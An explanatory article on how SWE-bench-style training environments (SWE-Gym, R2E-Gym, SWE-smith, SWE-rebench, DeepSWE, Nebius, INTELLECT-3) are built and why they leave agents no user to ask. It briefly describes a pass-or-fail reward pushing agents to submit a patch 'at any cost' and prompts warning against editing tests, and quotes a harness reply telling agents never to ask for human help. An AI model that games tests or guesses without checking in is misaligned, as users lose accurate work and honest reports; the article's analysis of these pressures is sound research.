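# Training coding agents in SWE-bench-style environments: what happens to asking the user

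## What is a SWE-bench task, and what turns it into a training environment?

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems, that measures how well a language model repairs real software. Each problem pairs a snapshot of a software project with a written report of a bug or missing feature. The model changes the code, and a program runs tests on the result. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023, when the best model they tried solved about 2% of the problems. The benchmark later became a standard test for coding agents, which are language models that open files, run commands and edit code over many steps.

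Other groups have since built far more problems to the same design, and they use them to train coding agents as well as to grade them. The trained agents work for people, who leave things out of their requests and will usually answer a question if asked. SWE-bench has no user to ask, so the model works from the written report alone.

### From a bug report to a task

SWE-bench tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Anyone who finds a bug or wants a feature can open an issue, a post describing it. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it.

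To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. They kept only those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files, which left about 11,400. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and checks the result, and programmers often add one with a fix to show that the bug is gone.

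The researchers then split each pull request into changes to test files, which became the task's tests, and all other changes, which became the "gold patch", or reference solution. (A patch is a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.) They restored the repository to its state just before the pull request, ran the tests, applied the gold patch and ran the tests again. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is a fail-to-pass test, and is evidence that a change has fixed the reported problem. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which catches fixes that break something else.

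SWE-bench excluded candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. It also excluded tasks whose tests called a function introduced by the original fix, since nobody could guess the function's name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

### One task from start to finish

One matplotlib task shows how little a task contains. A user reported that `subplots`, a charting function, accepted True or False for two of its settings but raised an error when given 1 or 0, which Python programmers often use in their place. The report had two lines of code that triggered the error, the error message, and a sentence saying the user expected 1 and 0 to work.

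The model sees the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix. Across the benchmark, the issue text averages 195 words and the repository averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, so much of the work is finding the code to change. The model does not see the tests, the gold patch, or what the programmers wrote to each other while they worked on the fix. Jimenez and colleagues stored some of that discussion as "hints" but left it out of their experiments.

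Anthropic's Claude 2 solved this task by adding a condition that let 1 and 0 through. The maintainers' patch instead treated any value that was not text as true or false, and it removed a related warning. Both versions pass the one fail-to-pass test and the 39 pass-to-pass tests. The grading program checks only what the code does when it runs, not whether a model's patch matches the gold patch.

The grading program starts with a clean copy of the repository, adds the test files, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes. A patch scores 0 if it fixes the reported bug but breaks one old feature, fixes only half the bug, or is formatted so badly that the program cannot apply it. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

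The score depends only on whether the tests pass. In 2023 there was little else to score, because the model wrote a single reply to a prompt that told it to respond with one patch file. Later systems work more like programmers, reading files, running code and revising. The SWE-bench project's website reports that the first of these, SWE-agent, raised the share of resolved tasks to 12.47%. The grading did not change, so an agent's score is the same whether or not it says it is unsure what the user wants or warns about a side effect. The designers chose this method because a benchmark needs answers that are easy to check, and running tests is quick and produces the same result for everyone. They also acknowledged that code that passes can still be less thorough, efficient or readable than what a person would have written.

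### What training needs that a test does not

To train a model on such tasks, a developer has the model attempt them many times and scores each attempt. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the program that supplies the opening instructions and the tools, runs the model's actions and decides when the attempt ends. Claude Code and OpenHands are harnesses, and the same model's score can differ considerably from one to another. An episode is one attempt, from the first prompt to the final grade. A trajectory is the record of an episode, consisting of the model's messages and actions and the results returned to it. These terms vary, and Anthropic, for example, calls the attempt a trial and the record a transcript.

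NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) describes how the company runs a training episode. Each episode starts in a container, an isolated environment that holds the repository and all the software it depends on. Inside the container, the harness alternates between calling the model and executing the model's commands, up to 100 times. When the trajectory is complete, a second copy of the container runs the tests on the model's patch. If the patch is correct, the episode gets a reward of 1, and training tries to raise this reward.

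Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a model in such an environment. Trainers run many episodes, discard the trajectories that fail the tests, and train a model to imitate the rest. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 491 successful trajectories, each about 19 turns long, from two strong commercial models and trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-Coder, to imitate them. The share of tasks its largest version resolved in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection from SWE-bench, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

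Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, including the failures. After each batch of episodes, the training procedure makes higher-reward behaviour more likely and lower-reward behaviour less likely. In NVIDIA's preliminary experiments, a batch is typically 512 episodes, made up of 32 attempts at each of 16 tasks. RL doesn't need examples of good solutions, as long as a reward can be computed for whatever the model produces.

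SWE-bench could not supply that, although it came with a training set. Jimenez and colleagues had gathered a further 19,000 issues with their fixes (19,008 by a later count) from 37 other Python projects. To get that many, they dropped the requirement that a pull request change the tests. They used the set to train SWE-Llama, which saw an issue and the relevant files and learned to reproduce the gold patch. The set works for this kind of imitation, but it has no installed software in which to run anything, and no tests known to fail before the fix and pass after it. If a model had answered a training task as Claude 2 answered the matplotlib task, with a correct patch that differed from the maintainers' own, nothing in the set could have shown that the patch worked. Pan and colleagues also concluded that the training set was good only for imitation learning.

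SWE-Gym added the missing parts for 2,438 tasks. For each task, the researchers installed the packages the project needed at that point in its history, ran the tests to confirm that the gold patch made a difference, and stored the result as a ready-made container image. This took about 200 hours of manual work and 10,000 hours of processor time. With these images, any model's patch can be tested and marked as pass or fail, which turns a collection of repair problems into a training environment.

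Newer projects have automated most of this labour. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) released more than 32,000 runnable tasks in 20 programming languages, intended for RL. They say a stable reward depends on correct installation, tests that give the same result every time, and agreement between the task's text and its tests. Better engineering can ensure correct installation and repeatable tests, but whether the text agrees with the tests depends on what a user wrote in an issue, perhaps years earlier, with no thought of training a model.

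### The missing user

Some issues leave out information that an agent needs to pass the hidden tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI's review of the benchmark, gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer reading the issue cannot tell whether the behaviour is a bug or intended. The hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting is going away, in the exact words the programmers chose while discussing the fix, so an agent that sees only the issue has almost no chance of passing.

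OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to find out how common such tasks were. Three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks, and the most severe rating counted, so one strict reviewer could flag a task. They flagged 38.3% for an underspecified issue, one that leaves open something the solution depends on, and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI thought this procedure was probably too strict. It selected 500 of the tasks that passed and published them as SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that OpenAI later abandoned the set, partly because some tests still rejected correct fixes and partly because models had seen the solutions in training.

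OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told reviewers to imagine an experienced engineer with the full code and the issue text, and added, "you are not able to ask for clarification". OpenAI treated an issue that left the engineer guessing as a defective test item and removed it. Badertdinov and colleagues later turned these instructions, written for a test, into a prompt for three language models, which screened the issues for their training tasks.

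Outside a test, the engineer in those instructions would have had other options. Checking in means stopping to involve the user, and it comes in three kinds:

- Asking what the user means. In the scikit-learn case, should the setting start working, or should it go? This is a clarifying question, a request for information about what the user wants.
- Asking permission. Here the request is clear, but the next step is one the user may not want taken without a word, such as deleting old data or changing a function that other teams rely on.
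- Reporting that the task cannot be done as stated, for instance because the bug does not occur in this version of the code, or because two parts of the request contradict each other.

Leaving all of this out of a benchmark doesn't mean that users don't matter. If a person had to answer questions during the test, some systems would get better answers than others, and the scores would partly measure the person. The people who wrote the original issues have moved on, and paying others to stand in for them in thousands of episodes would be expensive. It is also normal to test one ability by itself. A written exam forbids candidates to consult colleagues, but that doesn't mean good engineers work alone. OpenAI presented the clarity of the issues as an assumption of its set-up for reviewers to check, and made no claim about how software work is done. Jimenez and colleagues raised the problem of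 agents that misread what a person wants and carry out the task anyway, and hoped SWE-bench would help others study it.

Training uses the same setup, but with a reward that changes the model instead of a score that only measures it. Each task has a single written description, nobody to answer questions, and credit only for the final code. These conditions were meant to make measurement cheap and fair, and they are now present in every episode the agent learns from. They may do no harm, since a model might learn that nobody replies in this kind of exercise and keep asking questions everywhere else. But it might instead learn a general tendency to guess what the user wants, even when the user is there to answer.

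## How do SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith make their tasks?

How much an agent has to guess during training depends on what its task descriptions contain. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, open datasets from 2024 and 2025 that later training environments build on, differ in who writes those descriptions. SWE-Gym uses issues that people posted on GitHub. In R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, a language model writes the issues from the code change and a failing test.

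### SWE-Gym: issues that people wrote

For SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues followed SWE-bench as closely as they could. They searched GitHub for Python projects created before July 2022 with more than 500 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), more than 500 pull requests and at least 100 contributors. They ran SWE-bench's extraction script on the 358 repositories they found and got 64,689 candidate tasks, each with an issue, a snapshot of the code and a set of tests. They had not yet installed the software or checked that the tests could distinguish a right solution from a wrong one.

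The researchers then picked 11 repositories with many candidates and installed each version of the software themselves, using the project's configuration files from the time of the issue. They used SWE-bench's validation script to check that the gold patch made more tests pass. This left 2,438 tasks, nearly a third of them from the data-analysis library pandas. None of the 11 repositories appears in SWE-bench, so training on these tasks doesn't give a model practice on the projects later used to test it.

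The text of each task is the issue as its reporter wrote it. These texts average 240 words, against 195 in SWE-bench, but the reference solutions are more than twice as long, at 70 edited lines against 33. Pan and colleagues screened for clarity only in SWE-Gym Lite, a subset of 230 tasks for quick experiments. Following the filters of SWE-bench Lite, a similar subset of SWE-bench, they dropped tasks that had poorly described problems, needed edits in several files or very complex changes, or had tests that check an error message. The last filter targets cases much like the scikit-learn issue, where the hidden test required the exact wording of a warning.

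The other 2,208 tasks kept their original text. Many are outside the Lite subset only because they are large, but some are probably unclear. OpenAI's reviewers found many underspecified issues in SWE-bench, and SWE-Gym used the same script to collect issues from similar projects. An agent given an unclear task can only read the code, run it and guess.

### R2E-Gym: issues worked out from the fix

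A commit is a saved set of changes with a short message attached, and many commits have no GitHub issue behind them. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) built 8,135 tasks directly from commits, more than 2.5 times as many as could have been collected from GitHub issues.

R2E-Gym keeps small, self-contained commits, with at most five changed files outside the tests and at most 100 edited lines, and uses a language model to refine the selection. For each commit, scripts try different combinations of software versions until a build succeeds. If the commit came with tests, R2E-Gym runs them before and after the change to find the fail-to-pass tests. If it had none, a language model writes some, with the correct patch in its prompt.

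Jain and colleagues generated R2E-Gym's problem descriptions by backtranslation, which means producing a question from a known answer. A model given only the code change tended to write generic descriptions that missed the point of the change. Human issues often contain a failing test and its output, so they added these to the prompt. The full prompt contains the commit message, the patch, the changes to the test files, the test results before and after the fix, the failing assertions (the exact checks that did not hold) and some example issues.

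The guidelines in the prompt require the model to write as a human would, leave out the solution, and name both the input that causes the failure and the behaviour that should occur instead. One guideline reads, "Use concrete terms to describe the nature of the failure. Avoid vague terms".

One published example is an issue about aiohttp, a Python library for building web servers. Programmers using it can give names to "routes", the web addresses a server responds to. According to the issue, registering a route fails if its name contains both a dot and a colon. The issue includes a short program that triggers the failure with the name `test.test:test`, the full error message, and a statement that registration should succeed because the name follows the project's updated rules.

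A person who ran into this error could not be sure it was a bug, because the error message reads like a rule about permitted names. They would naturally ask the maintainers whether the rule is meant to exclude this combination. The scikit-learn user in OpenAI's example was in a similar position and did ask. In the aiohttp task, the question is answered before the agent starts, because the model that wrote the issue could see from the commit and its tests what the maintainers had decided.

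Another example issue, from the image library PIL, goes further and gives the agent the cause of the bug. Its title and description state that `thumbnail()` calls `load()` before `draft()`, so `draft()` returns nothing and cannot shrink the image before it loads. The issue doesn't propose a fix, but the obvious one is to swap the two calls. A user would more likely have noticed that making thumbnails took too much memory.

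An engineer with a thin bug report would have to ask the user which input fails, what should happen, and whether the current behaviour is deliberate. R2E-Gym's prompt puts all of this into the task. This is sensible in a training environment, because hidden tests that check something the text never mentions make the reward depend on luck. It also leaves the agent with little reason to ask anything. But when several tests fail, the guidelines let the model describe only the most informative one or a few, so the tests can still check something the issue leaves out.

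### SWE-smith: bugs put into working code

SWE-bench and SWE-Gym start from a bug that somebody fixed and rebuild the software as it was at the time, which is the part that takes the most work. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) starts with software that works today and adds bugs to it.

SWE-smith started from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages, kept those with at least 1,000 stars, and left out the 12 projects in SWE-bench. An agent installed each project and ran its tests. A researcher then reviewed the installation record and kept the project if more than 80% of its tests passed. This left 128 repositories. All the bugs in a project go into the same version of its code, so they share one container image. The images for the whole dataset take up 295 gigabytes, compared with 6 terabytes for SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks. The researchers estimate the human labour at about 20 hours.

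They inserted bugs in four ways:

- A language model damages a function (22,060 tasks). For most of these the researchers asked it outright for a subtle bug. For the rest they deleted the body of a function and asked the model to write it again from its name and description, so the bugs are honest mistakes.
- A script makes a random change to the structure of the code, such as deleting a loop or swapping the two branches of a condition (15,641 tasks). This costs nothing.
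- A script combines several of these bugs in one file or in neighbouring files (10,092 tasks).
- A language model undoes a real pull request in the current version of the code (2,344 tasks).

Yang and colleagues ran each project's tests on each broken version and kept the versions that made at least one previously passing test fail. About half of the 100,074 attempts qualified, giving 50,137 tasks. A correct solution makes the code behave as it did before. Except in the tasks made by reversing pull requests, nobody had reported the bug or wanted it fixed, so there was no user an agent could have asked.

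To write the issue text, the researchers gave a model the patch that caused the bug, the source code of a randomly chosen failing test, the output of the test run, and a real issue from SWE-bench Verified to imitate. They told the model to leave out the cause of the bug and the name of the failing test, and to include a way to reproduce the problem if it could. They also told it to copy the example's style, including its length, untidy formatting and any "flavor text". The resulting issue can look hastily written but still include details that people in a hurry tend to forget.

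Yang and colleagues say they did not check whether the text of a task was underspecified or gave away the solution. They also left the fail-to-pass tests in the repository, where the agent can run them, whereas SWE-bench keeps its tests hidden. For these reasons they consider the tasks suitable for training but not for evaluation. The visible tests also make vague text less of a reason to ask the user. The median task has six fail-to-pass tests, and the writer of the issue saw the code of only one, but an agent with an unclear issue can run the project's tests to see what is broken. People who ask for a new feature seldom supply tests that would let an agent do this.

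### Does it matter who writes the issue?

Two of the projects compared real and synthetic issue text. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 600 of their reversed pull requests, each with four different issue texts. They then trained a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-Coder on 259 successful trajectories from each of the four sets, and tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified.

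| Text of the training tasks | Resolved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates, filled in with facts such as the name of the broken file | 6.4% (± 1.5) |
| Source code and output of a failing test | 7.3% (± 1.9) |
| Issue written by a language model | 7.7% (± 1.5) |
| Original GitHub issue | 7.8% (± 1.8) |

The error ranges of all the results overlap, and the best and worst differ by about seven of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Jain and colleagues ran a simpler version of the comparison, training one model on 400 trajectories from real issues and another on 400 from synthetic ones. The models resolved 28.0% and 27.8% of the tasks, a difference of one task.

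R2E-Gym and SWE-smith both conclude that model-written issues are about as good for training as real ones. The evidence supports this for their purpose, which was to train models that fix well-described bugs, because SWE-bench Verified measures that skill. But the benchmark has no user, so its scores would not show whether one kind of issue text made a model less inclined to ask questions.

The comparisons also contain less vagueness than they might appear to. The "original" texts are issues that people wrote to the maintainers of public projects, and they had reason to explain themselves. Someone typing a request to a coding agent may write far less. Training on successful trajectories removes more of the vagueness, because an issue so unclear that Claude failed the task added nothing to the training data.

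The fixed templates come closest to a vague instruction. One of them, used for 5% of tasks, gives no information about the bug, and another reports only that some tests are failing. Claude solved 259 of the 600 tasks with these texts, compared with a little over 300 with either the model-written or the original issues. It could do this well because the failing tests were in the repository. From those trajectories, the student model could learn to search for a bug without a description, which is a different skill from finding out what a user wants.

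One result from the same experiment is relevant to asking the user. When a task's text already contained a failing test, Claude tended not to write a script to reproduce the bug, and the student model learned to do the same. On SWE-bench Verified, whose issues do not come with the failing test, the student trained on test-based texts tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 tasks, while the student trained on model-written issues tried in 379. So training on texts that supplied the test made the student less likely to reproduce bugs even when it had no test. Similarly, a model that always receives a full description of what the user wants might lose the habit of finding out. Yang and colleagues counted reproduction scripts, not questions, and used one small model, so the parallel is only suggestive.

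### What the trained models learned from

All three groups used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, training versions of Qwen-2.5-Coder on successful attempts by stronger commercial models. The table gives the results for the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters and resolved about 7% of SWE-bench Verified before this fine-tuning.

| | SWE-Gym | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,438 | 8,135 (4,578 used for training) | 50,137 |
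| Origin of the bug | Real, fixed in a pull request | Real, fixed in a commit | Inserted into working code |
| Author of the issue | GitHub users | Model given the fix and the failing tests | Model given the bug and a failing test |
| Trajectories imitated | 491 | 3,321 | 5,016 |
| Models imitated | GPT-4o (424), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (67) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| SWE-bench Verified after training | 20.6% | 34.4% | 40.2% |

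These scores are poor evidence about which pipeline makes better tasks, because the number of trajectories, the model that produced them and the harness all differed between projects. Yang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by training on 500 trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and got 28.2%. Much of their lead over SWE-Gym therefore came from having more data and a newer model to copy.

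The scores are also old. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four lightweight models from 2026 that resolve between 69.6% and 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified, though some of the benchmark's solutions may by now be in models' training data. When they came out, the three projects showed that training on a few thousand recordings of successful attempts at machine-made tasks could turn a weak open model into a usable software agent, which encouraged others to make many more such tasks.

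A student model trained by imitation copies how the other model worked as well as the code it wrote. R2E-Gym reports that its model resolved 34.4% of tasks when trained on Claude's written reasoning and actions, and 30.4% when trained on the actions alone. If Claude had asked a user something and used the answer, the student could have learned to do that too. The recordings contain no such exchange because no user took part.

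The tests only decided which recorded attempts to keep for training. On SWE-Gym tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in 491 of about 6,000 attempts. Of those successes, 192 came from runs on the Lite subset alone, so the clearest tenth of SWE-Gym supplied well over a third of its model's training data. R2E-Gym obtained at least one success on 2,048 of its 4,578 training tasks, and the other tasks contributed nothing to training. With SWE-smith, 36% of attempts passed. An unclear task could enter the training data only if the model attempting it guessed what the tests required, so the model being trained saw only guesses that worked.

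None of this is RL. Pan and colleagues came closest, by having their trained model attempt the SWE-Gym tasks and adding its 868 successes to the training data. The model's score on SWE-bench Lite then fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. With another harness, which leads the model through a fixed sequence of steps, two rounds of training on its own successes raised a small model's score from 7.0% to 10.0% and barely changed the large one's. They suggested RL as a next step, and other groups later used it on tasks of this kind. Any evidence of how the test reward itself affects asking the user has to come from those groups' work.

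Pan and colleagues also noted, in their list of future directions, that current settings for software agents "focus solely on task completion, neglecting human-in-the-loop collaboration". They called such collaboration essential to real software engineering and proposed simulating a user or learning from records of people working with agents. Most of the later effort on these datasets went into the other two directions on the list, making environments automatically and training with RL.

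### Larger versions in 2026

SWE-rebench V2, a dataset of more than 32,000 tasks from Badertdinov and colleagues, uses issues that people wrote. The pipeline starts from more than 29 million pull requests, and an agent works out how to install each project that passes the early filters. To remove unclear issues, the researchers kept a task only if all three judge models rated its text adequate to implement a solution from. SWE-Gym applied this screening only to its Lite subset.

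SWE-rebench V2 also records the name of each function that a task's tests call, along with its signature (the inputs it takes). SWE-bench had to drop tasks that depended on an unguessable name, but anyone training on SWE-rebench V2 can add the name to the prompt. For pull requests with no linked issue, Badertdinov and colleagues had a model write a problem description from the pull request's own description and its patch, then checked for descriptions that gave the solution away. This added another 120,000 tasks, so most of the released tasks have descriptions written by a model that had seen the solution.

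Chen and colleagues tried to make the bugs more realistic. They collected 13,407 real fixes from 688 repositories, reversed each one so that it introduced a bug, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to make similar changes in any file it is given. A second version of the model describes the bug in words, and another model then writes it into the code. Three software engineers compared these synthetic bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified and judged which they would be more likely to see at work. They chose the synthetic bug in 55.9% of cases for the direct version and 61.2% for the version that starts with a description.

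SWE-at-Scale generates its issue text with nearly the same method as SWE-smith. A model receives the faulty change, the source code and output of a failing test, and two example issues, then writes a report of the observed and expected behaviour. The four lightweight models resolved between 16.8% and 37.0% of the tasks from the second version, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the bugs are challenging. Low scores could also come from issue text that leaves out something the tests check, and the pass rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

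Neither project adds a user, and both treat an unclear request as a fault that the pipeline should prevent or filter out. Badertdinov and colleagues label their tasks for problems, including underspecified descriptions, to help trainers choose which tasks to use or leave out. The label for underspecified descriptions could also identify tasks where a question is worth asking, if the environment supplied someone to answer it.

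## Where is the user missing from a training episode?

Suppose an agent in training receives a task like the scikit-learn issue and needs to know whether the `copy` setting should start working or be removed. If the agent tries to ask, the outcome depends on its instructions and tools, how the harness handles a message, when the episode ends, and how the grade works. Several groups have published these details for their own training runs, and none of the set-ups described below has a person, or a stand-in who knows the answer, at any of these points.

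### Instructions and tools

An episode opens with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness puts before every task. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the cloud-computing company Nebius trained a coding agent, and prints the prompt in full. The prompt contains the line "Do not ask any questions to the environment, it's an automated system", and explains that this system can only execute commands. It also warns that editing the project's tests will cause an error in the system that evaluates the agent's performance.

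These instructions are accurate, since nobody is there to reply. They also give the model a cue that it is in an automated exercise, so any reluctance to ask the user might appear only with similar prompts.

Golubev and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt to collect their first successful attempts from the untrained model. In it, an agent repairs a script that prints prime numbers, then goes through a checklist before submitting. The agent has to confirm that it reproduced the error, that the fix removes it, that it thought about edge cases, and that it ran the existing tests. The checklist has no item on whether the agent understood what the author of the issue wanted.

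The harness also supplies the tools. Jain and colleagues gave their R2E-Gym agent four:

- a file editor, for viewing and changing files
- a search tool, for finding a term in a file or folder
- a shell, for running commands that need no further input while they run
- a submit tool, which ends the episode

None of these lets the agent contact a person. Jain and colleagues also gave the agent no internet access or browser, so it cannot read the project's online discussions. This restriction is reasonable because those discussions often contain the fix.

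An agent doesn't need an "ask" tool to ask the user a question. In an ordinary chat product, it writes a message and stops, and the user reads it and replies. The same could happen in training if the harness passed messages on to someone.

### What comes back when the agent writes a message

In the Nebius environment, every response must consist of reasoning followed by exactly one command. If the harness cannot find a command, it returns an error. In the published example of this error, the model explained a sensible edit but put it in the wrong kind of code block. A question to the user would presumably produce the same error, since it contains no command. The agent can write a question in its reasoning, but only the agent itself sees that text again on later turns.

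Golubev and colleagues began with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, some of which contained turns that had triggered a formatting error. They did not train the model to imitate those turns, so it learned to reproduce only turns with a valid command. This was meant to fix the untrained model's main weakness, badly formatted commands, but it would also have excluded any turn that contained only a question.

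OpenHands, an open-source harness, handles messages differently. According to its documentation, *Evaluation Harness*, it runs the agent's executable actions, such as shell commands, and returns the output. When the agent takes an action that can't be executed, usually sending a message to the user, the harness calls a function that produces a simulated user's reply.

The function that OpenHands shows for SWE-bench returns the same text whatever the agent wrote. The text begins, "Please continue working on the task on whatever approach you think is suitable." It then instructs the agent to send its answer to the user and run the exit command if it believes it has solved the task. It ends, in capitals, "IMPORTANT: YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP."

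If the agent keeps writing messages, the function's reply eventually also includes "If you want to give up, run:" and the exit command. This happens once the record contains two messages from the user's side, which a comment in the code describes as the agent having tried to talk three times. The agent runs the same command whether it has finished or given up.

In the scikit-learn case, an agent that asked whether to make `copy` work or remove it would get a reply that left it free to choose either and told it not to ask again. Unlike the Nebius prompt, this reply is recorded as a message from the user, so a model trained on such a record would see the user, not an automated system, telling it never to ask for help.

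According to the OpenHands documentation, the fixed reply keeps runs consistent and stops the agent from waiting for a person who will never answer. The documentation also describes the function as one that developers should replace to suit their own benchmark. A developer could replace it with a language model that answers the agent's questions from the full task description, but the SWE-bench configuration uses the fixed reply.

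This text may have ended up in SWE-Gym's training data, but that is unproven. Pan and colleagues collected their 491 successful trajectories with OpenHands, but they do not report how the harness answered messages, and the documentation describes an evaluation set-up. The connection is also unproven for R2E-Gym, whose harness Jain and colleagues built on top of OpenHands.

### Limits on turns and time

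A maintainer might answer a question within a minute, or the next day. When Jain and colleagues recorded attempts for their training data, they allowed ten minutes for a whole attempt, 90 seconds for any single action, and at most 40 steps. They set the time limits to deal with agents that start a process that never finishes, but the same limits would apply to an agent waiting for a person to answer.

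Other projects set higher caps on turns, though not to make room for conversation. Pan and colleagues allowed 30 turns in their first rounds of data collection and 50 in later ones. Golubev and colleagues allowed 40, then 80 so that the agent could tackle more complex problems. NVIDIA allows 100 rounds in training and 500 when it runs the benchmark. With the extra turns, an agent can read more code and run more tests, which can replace a question if the answer is in the repository, but not if only the user knows it.

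Developers also have reason to keep episodes short because training on software tasks is slow. NVIDIA reports that one training step on these tasks takes about 20 minutes at best, compared with about seven minutes for its other environments.

### How an episode ends

The agent ends a training episode by submitting. The Nebius prompt describes submission as the command that terminates the session, and the R2E-Gym submit tool works the same way. In everyday use, an agent can stop with a question and continue when the user replies, but neither environment has a way to pause the work until someone answers.

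One project also removed the place where an agent could leave a closing note. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a large open model, partly on software tasks and partly with R2E-Gym's harness. The harness had a `finish` tool that took a text description of the result, where an agent could have mentioned a doubt, such as "I assumed the setting should be removed". Senghaas and colleagues replaced it with a plain `submit` tool because the text "serves no use internally" and the model tended to write too much of it.

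This was a reasonable engineering decision, since nobody was going to read the text and producing it took computing time. In the same training run, the researchers kept a `finish` tool in a web research environment, where the model uses it to give its final answer and the reward depends on whether that answer is correct. The software tasks differ because the answer there is the code.

### A grade based only on the code

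As in SWE-bench, the tests run only on the agent's code changes. The Nebius set-up collects these with `git diff`, a command that lists changes in a repository.

An episode may also end with no changes. At least one fail-to-pass test then still fails, so the attempt counts as a failure without a separate rule for empty patches. The three RL projects described below publish no such rule. An agent that stops because the issue contradicts itself gets the same test result as one that wrote a wrong fix or never found the right file.

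Pan and colleagues measured how often their agents left the code untouched, and they treated a lower rate as better. After training on successful trajectories, the rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 44.9% to 14.5% of tasks for their mid-sized model but rose from 9.5% to 13.8% for the largest. Treating an empty patch as a fault makes sense for models this weak. Before training, the largest one repeated the same action three times in a row in 29.4% of the tasks, so many of its failures came from getting stuck. But the measure cannot distinguish an agent that is stuck from one that has a good reason to stop, and as agents improve, the second case should account for more of the empty patches.

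### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Imitation learning leaves attempts that end in an unanswered question out of the training data, while RL can use them to make the model less likely to repeat what it did. The size of this effect depends on details of the reward that differ between projects.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that the company trained with Agentica, a team that develops open RL software. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model, and used only RL. Training took six days on 64 NVIDIA H100 processors and used about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, along with R2E-Gym's four tools. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. The training method was a modified version of GRPO, which scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task. After 200 rounds, the model resolved 42% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up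 from 23%.

The reward is 1 if the patch passes a selection of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that submits unchanged code therefore gets 0, even if it asked a question first. Together AI leaves an episode out of the training update if it reaches the limit on steps, time or the amount of text the model can take in, so an episode spent entirely on asking questions would have no effect on the model.

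Together AI introduced this rule for a different reason. Agents sometimes arrive at a correct patch without knowing it and go on to edit unrelated files. Rewarding such an episode would reinforce the aimless edits along with the fix. Giving a reward only after a deliberate submission encourages the agent to test its work first. In a comparison on a smaller model, the rule prevented or delayed reward collapse during training.

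Together AI also tried RL on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym tasks, with limited improvement. On many of those tasks, every attempt failed. The company attributes R2E-Gym's advantage to a better progression from easy to hard problems. R2E-Gym's issue texts are also unusually explicit about what should happen. This might have helped, but Together AI did not test it.

**The Nebius agent.** Golubev and colleagues started from a larger open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which resolved 11% of SWE-bench Verified. Their tasks came from SWE-rebench, the predecessor of SWE-rebench V2. They cut its 21,336 tasks to 7,249, partly by removing those with unclear issue descriptions and those that required the agent to guess a name. Training the model to imitate 6,548 of its own successful attempts raised its score to about 20%, and RL raised it to 39%.

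The reward starts from the same 1 or 0, but a penalty applies to long episodes. If an attempt takes *n* steps and the cap is *T*, then from the tenth step onwards the reward changes by

(10 − *n*) / (*T* − 10)

With the initial cap of 40 steps, each step after the tenth lowers the reward by 1/30. An agent that solves the task in 25 steps gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that needs all 40 gets 0. An agent that fails after 40 steps gets −1, while one that submits unchanged code within ten steps gets 0. With the later cap of 80, each step after the tenth lowers the reward by 1/70.

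If the harness counts a rejected message as a step like any other, a question after the tenth step would therefore lower the agent's reward by 1/30 of a point and return only an error. The penalty also makes an early exit score better than a long failure, but the agent gets nothing for explaining why it stopped. Golubev and colleagues remark that a pass-or-fail reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when the patch is unlikely to be right.

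They also disagree with leaving overlong episodes out of training. In their experience, the agent is repeating itself in many of these episodes, and if trainers discard them, the model never learns not to do this. By this reasoning, an agent that kept sending messages until it ran out of turns should count as a failure too.

**INTELLECT-3**, Prime Intellect's model, is the largest of the three, with 106 billion parameters. Senghaas and colleagues spent two months on training and experiments, using 512 NVIDIA H200 processors. They first fine-tuned the model on conversations, reasoning problems and agent tasks, then used RL on mathematics, programming puzzles, science questions, logic games, web research and software engineering.

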